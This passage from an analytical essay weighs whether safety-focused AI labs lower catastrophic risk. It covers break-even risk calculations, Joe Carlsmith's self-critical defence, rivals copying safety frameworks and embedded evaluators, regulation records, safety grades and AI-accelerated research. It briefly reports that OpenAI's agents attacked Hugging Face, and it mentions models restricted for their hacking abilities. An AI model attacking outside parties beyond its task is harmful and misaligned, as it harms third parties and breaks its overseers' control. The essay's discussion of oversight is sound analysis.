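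The argument from policy influence has a similar weakness. A large AI company can get a hearing from lawmakers when a small nonprofit might not, but this helps only if the company asks for rules that would restrain it. Amodei's November proposals for legislation would restrain Anthropic as well as its competitors. But Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher at Anthropic, wrote before he joined that he might well have pushed harder for regulation than the company had.

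### Attracting talent

Some researchers would refuse to work at a lab they thought reckless, and a safety-focused lab gives them somewhere to work. This lowers the risk if they do more good there than they would have done in a government, a nonprofit or another company, and if they remain willing to object after they join.

Carlsmith took seriously the complaint that Anthropic already employs too much of the small AI safety community. He worried about groupthink and reluctance to criticise the company. Before joining, he agreed with Anthropic that he could publish his views on AI without its approval, except when writing about his own work there. He still expected informal pressure and accepted that he was adding to the concentration.

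Karnofsky expected a slowdown if safety-minded people left the industry, because many of them work on making AI more capable. A lab's good reputation can therefore do another kind of harm by drawing people who fear AI into speeding it up, so their work should be counted as both a benefit and a harm.

### A break-even calculation

Even when the mechanisms all work, the lab can still do harm if it speeds up the race enough. The example below uses invented numbers to illustrate the comparison. "Risk" means the chance that the first superintelligence causes a catastrophe, before counting any acceleration the lab causes.

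| Invented input or result | Large safety advantage | Small safety advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Risk if the lab had never existed | 30% | 30% |
| Chance that the lab's system comes first | 25% | 25% |
| Risk if the lab's system comes first | 20% | 28% |
| Risk if a rival's system comes first | 28% | 30% |
| Total risk with the lab | 26% | 29.5% |
| Acceleration that would cancel the benefit | 4 points | 0.5 points |

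With a large safety advantage, the total risk is a quarter of 20% plus three-quarters of 28%, or 26%. The lab lowers the risk from 30% by 4 points, so it does good on balance only if the acceleration it causes adds less than 4. Of the 4-point reduction, 2.5 points come from displacement, because the lab has a 25% chance of replacing a system that is 10 points more dangerous. The other 1.5 come from safer practices at its rivals, which make their systems 2 points less risky in the 75% of cases where one of them wins.

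If the lab is only slightly more careful than its rivals, and they copy nothing important from it, the margin shrinks to half a point. A modest acceleration could easily outweigh that by leaving everyone less time for safety research.

The same numbers illustrate Amodei's tension. If the lab with the large advantage doubled its chance of coming first to 50%, the total risk would fall from 26% to 24%. Pushing harder would be worthwhile only if the extra acceleration added less than 2 percentage points of risk. Nobody can measure these quantities that precisely, so people who agree about nearly everything else can disagree about whether a lab should exist.

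### The defence from someone who expects it may fail

Carlsmith published an unusually self-critical defence in November 2025, when he left Open Philanthropy to help design the character of Anthropic's models. He put the probability that technology of this kind destroys humanity's future in the double digits. He wrote that Anthropic itself has a serious chance of causing human extinction or disempowerment, or of playing an important part in it, and that everyone who works there should face that fact.

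He also thought that no developer had an adequate plan for building superintelligence. The best plan he could find was to hope that controlling a superintelligence needs no rapid scientific advance and, if it does, to have weaker AI systems do the research. Those systems might be faulty or even hostile, and people would have to check their increasingly difficult research under heavy commercial and political pressure.

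He still judged that Anthropic's expected benefits outweigh its expected harms. His reasons resemble the mechanisms above: a frontier lab can study its own models, share evidence of danger, set an example and support regulation. He thought Anthropic was unusually likely to do these things, and that they outweighed its contribution to the race. He also felt worse about the AI industry when he imagined it without Anthropic.

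He was less sure of this than he wanted to be, and he pointed out a weakness in the thought experiment. If Anthropic did not exist, some of its staff might be regulators or independent researchers, and others might be making OpenAI or Google DeepMind more careful, or simply faster. The example's invented 30% risk without the lab depends on what these people would do, and it is the hardest number to estimate. He also distrusted any case for Anthropic that relied on the company doing the right thing when that would cripple its business.

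Carlsmith thought the only viable justification for the present risk was that someone else might build superintelligence anyway. He did not think its medical and economic benefits could justify that risk. He supports a well-designed global halt until scientists understand far better how to proceed safely, and he thinks a wiser world would not allow any company, including Anthropic, to do what it is doing. *Claude's Constitution*, which he helped to write for Anthropic, admits more mildly that "a wiser and more coordinated civilization" would probably develop AI with more caution and less commercial pressure.

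In November, Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He cited authoritarian states, AI's great benefits and his belief that people can build it safely, and said Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed that. If every rival agreed to stop on verifiable terms, Carlsmith's justification for building superintelligence would disappear, but two of Amodei's three reasons would remain.

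### Does it matter that others would do it anyway?

Some critics reject the argument that a lab may build dangerous AI because others would build it less safely. One argued that if several people are planning to murder Bob, you still may not try to murder him yourself, even by a method slightly less likely to succeed. Defenders compare the lab to a surgeon who performs a dangerous operation on a dying patient. The critic replied that surgeons need consent, and nobody has obtained it from the people whose lives are at stake.

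Philosophers have long argued about the excuse that somebody else will do the job if you refuse. *Making No Difference* (2021), a set of Pomona College course notes, discusses Jonathan Glover's treatment of it, using the example of a job in a chemical weapons laboratory. Glover defends the view that only an action's consequences determine whether it is right. On that view, taking the job is wrong only if it makes things worse, and a safety-focused lab would have a stronger defence than the chemist because it claims to make things better.

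In *Principles for the AGI Race*, former OpenAI researcher William Saunders takes a position between these two. He accepts that consequences matter but says nobody should impose significant risks on others "without overwhelming evidence of net benefit". A margin of 4 points, calculated from guesses, would not meet that standard. He also doubts that people who have spent years building something and making it safe can think critically about its dangers, which is a reason to have someone outside the lab make the final judgement.

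Carlsmith's response is strongest against the idea that a lab should do what it wants every lab to do. That idea makes sense for littering, where people who think alike can improve things by all following the same rule. But some AI developers say they will press ahead whatever others do, so they would keep going even if Anthropic stopped. Carlsmith does not accept every excuse of this form, and gives the example of someone who says others will build AI anyway but really just wants to be part of the action.

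The murder analogy is harder for Carlsmith to answer, because it concerns what a person may do even when their refusal changes nothing. He says only that he has a fairly strong intuition that some of the safety researchers he knows at AI companies are acting rightly, judged by moral rules as well as by results. In his later essay, he says one possible reason for a lab to drop out is a refusal to be the one that destroys humanity, even if another lab would do it instead. Anyone who adopts that rule still has to decide how much risk is too much, since almost no powerful technology is completely safe. A double-digit percentage chance of ending human civilisation would exceed nearly any limit they chose.

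## Have safety-focused labs made their rivals more careful?

Rival labs have copied several practices that Anthropic adopted early, but they usually had other reasons too. Governments were asking for the same thing, or the rival had just had an accident. Anthropic is the only safety-focused lab whose influence anyone can test, since SSI has published almost nothing that others could copy.

In the table, evidence of influence is strong if a rival's change closely resembles the original and nothing else explains it well. It is moderate if the change closely resembles the original but has another likely cause, and weak if that other cause would probably have been enough on its own.

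| Practice | Early adopters | Who followed | Other likely causes | Evidence of influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety frameworks | Anthropic, September 2023 | OpenAI, December 2023; Google DeepMind, May 2024; Meta and xAI, February 2025 | Government requests and summit pledges | Moderate for OpenAI and Google DeepMind, weak for Meta and xAI |
| Outside tests before release | OpenAI and Anthropic, early 2023 | Google DeepMind | Government testing | Weak |
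| Published risk reports | Anthropic, October 2025 | OpenAI in part, November 2026 | OpenAI's own incidents | Weak |
| Interpretability methods | Anthropic, October 2023 | OpenAI and Google DeepMind, mid-2024 | Normal scientific exchange | Strong for the method, weak for safer models |
| Embedded evaluators | Anthropic, September 2026 | OpenAI, promised in September and begun in November 2026 | The Hugging Face attack and a White House agreement | Moderate |

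### Safety frameworks

In March 2023 Anthropic said it planned to commit publicly to building models beyond a certain capability only if it could meet safety standards. It published these commitments that September as its Responsible Scaling Policy. Over the next eight months, OpenAI and Google DeepMind released frameworks with much the same structure. Each lists dangerous capabilities, sets thresholds for them and ties safeguards to those thresholds.

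But the idea was not Anthropic's alone. METR, then called ARC Evals, was promoting it to the whole industry, and the British government had asked leading labs to publish their safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023. Google DeepMind released its framework four days before the next summit, in Seoul. At that summit, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks by the Paris summit in February 2025, and Meta and xAI published theirs that month.

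Mistral and the Chinese company Z.ai (then called Zhipu AI) made the same promise in Seoul. But neither had published a full framework when reviewers gathered evidence for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which grades companies on safety. Their public promise and Anthropic's example had not been enough to get them to publish one.

Law is now a simpler explanation for further progress than the influence of safety-focused labs. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute found that five companies had expanded their frameworks as American and European legal deadlines approached, though some of the frameworks still lacked measurable thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who makes the decisions. But the reviewers also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause, in some cases because competitors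 might not pause.

### Outside testing and risk reports

ARC Evals examined early versions of both GPT-4 and Claude in early 2023, so OpenAI did not need Anthropic's example to let outsiders test its models. By 2026 OpenAI had overtaken Anthropic on risk assessment in the Future of Life Institute's index, partly because it worked with a wider range of outside testers.

The US government has also put pressure on both companies. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) reported in *AISN #77* that OpenAI first limited GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners" at the government's request, so that officials could assess it. The government had earlier told Anthropic to restrict two of its models because of their hacking abilities.

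A lab can accept this kind of testing and remain almost as dangerous as before. METR (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks before release and could not establish an upper limit on what the model could do. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that outsiders have often seen only the finished model, shortly before release. Tests at that stage could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development.

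In its public Risk Reports, Anthropic makes a case for how dangerous its models are, and METR has reviewed several of these reports. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in mid-July was low. But it thought those models had plausibly already crossed one of Anthropic's early-warning thresholds for AI-run research.

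No rival has clearly copied this arrangement. The nearest equivalent is OpenAI's use of safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that an activity is safe enough. The idea comes from older industries such as nuclear power, and OpenAI introduced safety cases after its agents attacked Hugging Face.

### Interpretability research

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a model. Chris Olah led much of the early work at Google and OpenAI before he co-founded Anthropic, so the field did not start with a safety-focused lab.

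Anthropic helped to popularise the sparse autoencoder, a method that separates a model's internal activity into patterns that people can recognise. It published results on a small model in October 2023. OpenAI applied the method to GPT-4 in June 2024, and Google DeepMind released tools based on it a month later. Independent researchers had published similar results shortly before Anthropic, so its rivals might have adopted the method anyway.

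Interpretability is the clearest case of a practice spreading, but a rival can copy a published method with very little effort and without changing how it trains or sells models. Some of the Future of Life Institute's reviewers also doubted that interpretability would do enough, because "detection is not prevention".

### Embedded evaluators

A rival's response most closely matched a safety-focused lab's action in September 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access, and called on governments to make other frontier labs do the same. Altman promised similar access at OpenAI on 12 September. By 18 September, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft had also spoken in favour of embedding outside organisations, and more than 100 people had signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum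 Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026).

The speed and the shared wording suggest that Anthropic influenced at least the form of OpenAI's promise. But everyone was also reacting to the Hugging Face attack, which Amodei gave as one of his two reasons for acting. Google had already been moving towards more outside scrutiny. In July, Hassabis asked for an American-led organisation to test the most advanced models independently, according to PYMNTS's *Google DeepMind Chief Calls for US-Led Body to Test Frontier AI Models* (2026). In late August, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced a Google DeepMind trial of a new kind of outside test.

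The government then added its own pressure. On 29 September the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia, along with OpenAI's president, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which has no legal force. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) explains that the accord asks companies for internal controls, an internal team to check them, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and oversight by an independent committee of the board.

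OpenAI presented the programme it announced in November as a way of keeping its commitments under the Accord. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, noted that the company did not mention Altman's earlier promise. He welcomed the programme because nobody had forced OpenAI to start it, but judged that it did not give evaluators the access Altman had promised.

The details support him. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that none of the four chosen organisations could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of them seemed able to talk to employees. Evaluators at one of the two, Apollo Research, can speak freely only with staff OpenAI approved in advance. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of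 work and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

The programme is also short. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week stay. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* had recommended continuous assessment, with detailed public reports at least quarterly. A third organisation, Goodfire, will study the internals of OpenAI's models mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers, which Mowshowitz thought looked a lot like contract work.

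Anthropic's version goes further but also has problems. METR had begun to receive employee-like access by 15 October, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), and reported three weeks later on how far AI was speeding up the company's research. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to prevent confidential information from accelerating other developers. That concern is reasonable, but readers still cannot check METR's conclusions for themselves.

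Another problem is METR's independence. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR is too small, that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has, and that it is socially too close to the people it assesses. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. It has published a disagreement about the early-warning threshold, which is some evidence that it can still criticise Anthropic, but it cannot make the company act on the criticism.

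The consulting firm Accenture, another of Anthropic's evaluators, also has a business helping clients use Claude. Anthropic says in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that it and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. In their letter of the same day, the signatories gathered by the AI Evaluator Forum asked that evaluators have no other significant commercial business with the labs they assess.

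### Amodei's evidence from recruits

Amodei claims a more direct influence. He says rivals take more interest in a responsible practice after hearing that it drew candidates to Anthropic, and that customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

The mechanism is plausible, because AI companies compete fiercely for a small number of researchers. But Amodei has a strong interest in believing that it works. He calls the practice "X" and names neither a company nor a date, so nobody can check whether the rival changed or had another reason to. He also says that people underestimate the effects because they are often implicit. That may be true, but it would also be a convenient explanation for the lack of evidence if there were no effects. It would be much better evidence if a former manager at a competitor confirmed that losing recruits had changed a decision.

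### The labs' record on regulation

A lab can also change its rivals' behaviour through law, which applies even to companies that would not follow its example. Anthropic's record on legislation is mixed, though better than OpenAI's.

The first big test was SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have required developers of the most expensive models to adopt safety plans and undergo audits. In July Anthropic said it would support the bill only if legislators amended it. It wanted them to limit the state's power to punish a lab before any harm occurred and to drop a proposed state agency. After legislators made many of the changes, Amodei told the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks, although he was not certain. OpenAI opposed the bill, arguing that regulation of this kind should come from the federal government. Musk, whose company xAI gets a failing grade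 in the latest safety index, supported it. The governor vetoed the bill.

Critics say Anthropic weakened the strongest bill on offer and then gave it only lukewarm support. This complaint is well founded, since Anthropic openly asked for weaker enforcement. Critics also suspect that Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and sells it computing power, influenced Anthropic's objections to rules for cloud providers. Anthropic's defenders can reply that a narrower bill had a better chance of becoming law and that its qualified support was still more than OpenAI offered. There is no sign that this support changed OpenAI's position.

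In 2025 Anthropic endorsed SB 53, a narrower California bill, about three weeks before it became law. OpenAI did not endorse it, and asked the governor to treat companies that followed certain federal or European rules as complying with the state's. SB 53 requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. It made something Anthropic already did a legal duty for its competitors, while placing little burden on Anthropic itself. Such a duty is probably the most lasting form of influence a lab can have on its rivals.

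Anthropic was less helpful on New York's RAISE Act. After legislators passed the bill in June 2025, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark complained about unclear definitions and a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. He also warned that fines for "minor, technical violations" would be "a real risk to smaller companies". Alex Bores, who wrote the bill, gave a good answer to that last point when he replied that it covered only companies spending more than $100 million on computing for their final training runs. Clark also wanted labs to have a chance to correct problems before facing enforcement, which Bores thought would make the law ineffective. The governor signed an amended version that December, which kept the 72-hour deadline, and both Anthropic and OpenAI welcomed it.

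Since then, people at the two companies have funded opposing sides. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) describes a political fund that began with more than $100 million from donors including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, to discourage AI regulation. Its first target was Bores, who was then running for Congress. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute told both OpenAI and Google DeepMind to bring their policy positions into line with their safety promises, but did not make this one of their main recommendations for Anthropic.

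Voluntary measures can also help opponents of regulation. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) described the White House Accord as making industry self-regulation the government's response to a run of safety failures. Trump praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing", and his adviser David Sacks said they were accepting responsibility. Amodei signed but called the Accord only "a start", and in November he proposed legislation. But if politicians treat such promises as a substitute for law, a lab that persuades its rivals to make them may delay the rules that would bind everyone.

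### What the grades show

The Future of Life Institute has graded AI companies on the same scale since 2024. *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024* relays the first results, Fortune (2025) reported the December 2025 results, and eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) gives the latest scores, out of 4.

| Company | Late 2024 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
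|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C | C+ | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | D+ | C+ | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | D+ | C | C (2.01) |
| Meta | F | D | Passed, in fourth place |
| xAI | D− | D | F |
| DeepSeek | Not graded | D | F |
| Mistral | Not graded | Not graded | F |

Anthropic has come first each time, but its lead over OpenAI is now 0.38 points, less than half a letter grade. OpenAI and Google DeepMind improved more than Anthropic between 2024 and 2025, as expected in a race to the top. They also compete most directly with Anthropic for safety-minded researchers. But both had safety teams before Anthropic existed, and the summit pledges came due over the same period.

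These comparisons are rough, partly because the panel and the criteria have changed between editions. The reviewers rely on published material and companies' survey answers, so a lab can gain marks by being more open without being safer. The latest edition uses evidence up to 3 June 2026, before the Hugging Face attack and the promises that followed it. The Institute is a campaigning group, although outside experts assign the grades.

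Even the leading companies scored no higher than C− for existential safety, which covers plans for keeping very advanced AI under control. This category matters most to people who want the labs closed. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) described the July results as a sign that the voluntary system was weakening before governments had built a lasting replacement.

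The widest gap is between the three leading labs and the companies that failed. xAI fell from fourth place to seventh between the last two editions, despite three years of Anthropic's example. A race to the top puts little pressure on a company that doesn't compete for safety-minded staff or customers. One careless lab with a sufficiently capable model could still cause a disaster, however much the others had improved.

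## Have safety-focused labs sped up AI development?

A safety-focused lab may bring dangerous AI closer, even if it also sets a good example. Critics say that people who feared AI did much of the work that started the current race, and that the safety practices they have since spread don't make up for the lost time.

A lab can speed up AI development by making discoveries that others copy, releasing products that rivals feel they must answer, drawing money and talented people into the industry, or building AI tools that do AI research. It is responsible only for the speedup it caused, which depends on how soon someone else would have done the same.

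### The discoveries behind GPT-3

The most serious evidence concerns OpenAI before Anthropic existed. Musk, Altman and others founded OpenAI in 2015, a year after Google bought DeepMind, partly because they did not trust Google to develop such a powerful technology. OpenAI was meant to be a safer alternative, but its researchers then did more than anyone else to establish that language models improve predictably as they get bigger.

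Amodei's team worked on GPT-2 partly for safety reasons. In 2017 Amodei, Christiano and colleagues had published a method for training AI on people's judgements of which of two attempts is better, and Amodei wanted to try it on a system that could hold a meaningful conversation. The method later helped turn raw language models into products that people would pay for.

In January 2020, Amodei, his fellow physicist Jared Kaplan and others published the scaling laws, formulas that relate a model's prediction error to its size, its training data and the compute used to train it. Each tenfold increase in compute, if used well, cut the error by roughly a tenth. A company could now estimate how good a larger model would be before paying to train it. Amodei, Kaplan and two of their co-authors went on to co-found Anthropic.

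GPT-3 followed that year, with ten times as many parameters as any earlier model of its type. According to the journalist Karen Hao's book on OpenAI, Amodei wanted to train it on all 10,000 chips of a new Microsoft supercomputer, when PhD students at top universities considered ten chips a luxury. Some colleagues argued for smaller steps. Amodei planned to scale up as fast as possible but delay the release, so that OpenAI would have time to make the model safe. OpenAI announced a commercial service based on GPT-3 that June.

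Hao reports that DeepMind gave more resources to language models after GPT-3. Researchers at Google and Meta unsuccessfully asked their managers to do the same, and Chinese companies became interested but did not drop other projects. GPT-3 therefore influenced researchers at rival companies about two years before it influenced most of their executives.

Defenders argue that these discoveries were coming anyway. Google researchers had invented the transformer, the design underlying all these models, and Joel Hestness and colleagues at the Chinese company Baidu had reported similar scaling patterns in 2017. But Google's leaders declined to invest heavily even after seeing GPT-3's results, so they seem unlikely to have done so as early without it. One critic guesses that a product like ChatGPT would have arrived at least a few years later without OpenAI. A delay of a year or more seems plausible.

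Copied designs may matter less than this history suggests. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using the public designs and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Newer data made training 12 times more efficient, and newer designs 3.7 times. Their largest runs used about a millionth of the compute that Anthropic expected in 2023 to need for its next frontier model, so the ratio may differ at the frontier. The experiment also can't measure the main effect of the scaling laws, which was to persuade companies to spend.

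Anthropic has been more careful, and said in 2023 that it generally does not publish research that makes models more capable. The criticism about giving discoveries to competitors therefore applies much more to its founders' earlier work on scaling laws than to the company. Competitors would still have those findings if Anthropic closed now.

### The chatbot that Anthropic held back

Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and chose to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel reported in The Atlantic in 2023 that OpenAI's leaders heard rumours of a chatbot from Anthropic, and that in November 2022 they gave staff a few weeks to launch one first. To save time, the staff put a chat interface on GPT-3.5, which OpenAI already had.

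OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. In response, Google's management declared a "code red", Meta changed its strategy, and Chinese investors began to fund large models seriously. Anthropic did not release Claude commercially until March 2023.

If that account is right, Anthropic hastened the most influential release in the industry's history just by being a competitor, even while holding back its own model. But the effect on timing was probably small. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023, and it would probably have offered a chatbot by then. If so, the rumour brought the boom forward by less than four months. Without internal records, it is also hard to tell how much Anthropic mattered compared with OpenAI's other reasons to hurry.

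### Competition since 2024

Anthropic has since competed openly on capability. Its Claude 3 Opus model became popular with programmers in 2024. That October, Anthropic was the first to release an agent that could operate a web browser, and OpenAI released one three months later. Anthropic previewed its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025, and OpenAI and Google had competing products by that summer.

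These short gaps suggest that rivals were responding to Anthropic. They also suggest that the rivals were already well advanced, since a company is unlikely to build such a product from nothing in three months.

OpenAI took the largest technical step of the period in September 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that capabilities began to improve faster around then, although one of its four measures showed no change. After METR published its assessment of Anthropic in November 2026, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist separated the trend by company in a LessWrong thread, *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, and found that OpenAI's rate of improvement roughly doubled in 2024, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. Anthropic therefore followed in the first acceleration,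 and any claim that it sets the industry's pace applies mainly to the past year.

### Money and people

Safety research can help fund the AI race by producing models that impress investors. Amodei's team built GPT-2 partly for safety research. Hao writes that Bill Gates was the last holdout at Microsoft over investing in OpenAI, because he wanted an AI that could digest books and answer scientific questions. A demonstration of an enlarged GPT-2 in April 2019 won him over, and Microsoft invested $1 billion that year.

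In 2023 Anthropic told investors it needed to spend $1 billion over 18 months. In May 2026 it raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion, according to Quartz. SSI has raised billions too. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Anthropic's revenue has been growing about tenfold a year and OpenAI's three- to fourfold. He counted the frontier companies' revenue without Google's Gemini, and as Anthropic's share of the total increased, the total's annual growth rose from 3.2-fold in 2024 to 4.7-fold in 2025. Much of that revenue pays for compute.

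Some of this money would have gone into AI even without Anthropic, since investors would have put it into OpenAI or Google and programmers would have bought other coding agents. The supply of advanced chips is also nearly fixed in the short run, so one lab's purchases partly reduce what other labs can buy. Over several years, though, higher demand leads manufacturers to build more factories, and the extra money then increases the total supply of compute.

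Safety-focused labs probably drew in some people who would not otherwise have worked on frontier AI. Funders and career advisers worried about AI risk encouraged engineers to join Anthropic, but nobody has published a count of how many of them would have refused to work at a less careful lab.

### AI that does AI research

A lab that builds a good coding agent can use it to build the next model faster, and so can every rival that buys the agent or makes its own. Anthropic published figures on this in June in *When AI builds itself*, and OpenAI did the same in September in *Research acceleration* (2026). EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reported OpenAI's updated figures in November.

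OpenAI also released data on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for METR, uses the data to calculate how quickly prediction error fell.

| Measure | Earlier | Latest | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of Anthropic's merged code that Claude wrote | Low single digits, before February 2025 | Over 80%, May 2026 | Anthropic |
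| Code merged per Anthropic engineer per day | 2024 level | 8 times as much, spring 2026 | Anthropic |
| OpenAI research tasks of 2–4 human hours that agents finished unaided | 23%, March 2026 | 46%, October 2026 | EconoTimes |
| The same for tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% | EconoTimes |
| Yearly fall in OpenAI's prediction error (log-perplexity) | 0.022, from 2022 to early 2026 | 0.156, since February 2026 | Cotra and Denain |

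Anthropic says that the eightfold increase in code almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. A simple economic model gives a rough estimate of the gain. It assumes that coding was half of a researcher's work, and that output depends equally on code and on everything else. If only coding has sped up, output has grown by a factor of the square root of 8, or about 2.8. If Claude also uses 1.8 times as many lines as a person to do the same thing, the factor falls to about 2.1. Anthropic's research staff gave a higher estimate in March, when the median of 130 respondents thought they produced about four times as much with AI, though the company expects that the true figure was somewhat lower.

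The gains are also uneven. In one of Anthropic's standard tests, the model has to make a small training program run faster. Anthropic's best model achieved a 52-fold speed-up in April 2026, up from about threefold a year earlier. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. But people still choose most of the problems. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for the systems that run finished models. In the first half of the year, people had to step in at least once in over half of the 4–8 hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed.

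The best evidence about overall speed comes from METR's 11-week investigation at Anthropic. METR estimated that the company was improving its models at about twice its earlier pace. This estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and including other labs' models lowers it to 1.4 times. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance.

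Ajeya Cotra of METR, who did not work on that investigation, thinks a doubling would mean that researchers have become far more productive. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), she reasons that progress comes from growth in training compute as well as better algorithms. If algorithms had supplied two-thirds of progress and compute kept growing at its old rate, algorithms would have to improve 2.5 times as fast to double the overall pace. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and the compute for experiments does not grow faster, labour would have to speed up by a factor of 2.5 squared, or about six. Cotra raises this to about ten, with great uncertainty, because ideas become harder to find.

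Cotra's result depends heavily on the starting figure. If Anthropic's overall pace has risen 1.4 times instead of doubling, the same calculation has algorithms improving 1.6 times as fast and labour speeding up by only about 2.6 times, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. Cotra says that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. That extrapolation is much weaker if the pace has risen only 1.4 times.

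Others doubt that AI assistance explains the change at all. Nostalgebraist suggested that Anthropic's late-2025 jump was the same gain from reasoning training that OpenAI had got a year earlier. There is a similar dispute about OpenAI's pretraining. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) observed that it had barely improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), another LessWrong user argued that OpenAI had fixed a long-standing problem with larger training runs, then applied two years of ordinary human research at once. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reported that METR discussed on 5 December why two broader indexes of capability show no matching break.

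None of these figures isolates how much safety-focused labs have sped up AI development. OpenAI's numbers cover only OpenAI, and METR compared Anthropic with its own past rather than with what would have happened without Anthropic. A lab that doubles its pace may also be mostly catching up with others. Fist and Khan, of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, pointed out that Epoch AI's general index showed no recent speed-up as of August. However, that index doesn't cover unreleased models, where METR found some of the clearest signs of acceleration.

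### Would it have happened anyway?

Defenders of the safety-focused labs say that chips and money set the pace of AI. Every lab depends on a few chip manufacturers, and most good ideas become useful only with enough hardware. Google had the transformer, its own chips and an unreleased chatbot before ChatGPT appeared, and OpenAI would have trained GPT-4 even if Anthropic had not existed. They argue that because several strong teams were so close together, removing one would have delayed the field by months at most. In June, Anthropic applied the same reasoning to the future, arguing that a pause by one lab would only change who leads.

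OpenAI's experience this summer gives some support to the idea that if one lab closed, others would use its chips. In August, OpenAI restricted work on a model called Astra because of the model's hacking abilities. The computing capacity assigned to Astra-class models fell by 59% within a week, but researchers shifted work to other models, which offset about 85% of the fall. If chips can be reassigned that easily within a company, they could probably be reassigned between companies too, though more slowly.

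A rough calculation shows how one might estimate that a lab sped up AI development by months. Suppose one lab does a quarter of all frontier research, and rivals would have used half of its staff and chips if the lab had never existed. Total effort would then have been an eighth lower. If progress were proportional to effort, two years of progress would have taken about 27 months, a little over three months longer.

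That calculation leaves out rivals' reactions. ChatGPT mattered because it led Google, Meta and Chinese investors to change their plans, and a lab that provokes others to spend can have an effect much greater than its own share of the work. The claim about chips also explains the recent past less well, since METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not account for Anthropic's acceleration.

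The defence is fairly convincing for Anthropic from its founding until about 2024, when it was usually following OpenAI. It is much weaker for OpenAI between 2019 and 2022, when Google had the means to build similar products but chose not to spend the money. Since about 2024, Anthropic has taken the lead with coding agents that also speed up research, and this could be accelerating AI development by more than a few months.

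Settling the question would require knowing why rivals changed their plans. Minutes and emails from OpenAI in late 2022 could show whether the rumour about Anthropic was decisive. Records of how Google and Meta set their compute budgets could show which releases they were responding to. An interruption at one lab could also help, if outsiders could see whether its competitors slowed down, carried on or hurried to take advantage. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks this summer, but the pause was too short to be a good test, and its effects are too hard to separate from those of the industry's shock at the Hugging Face attack.

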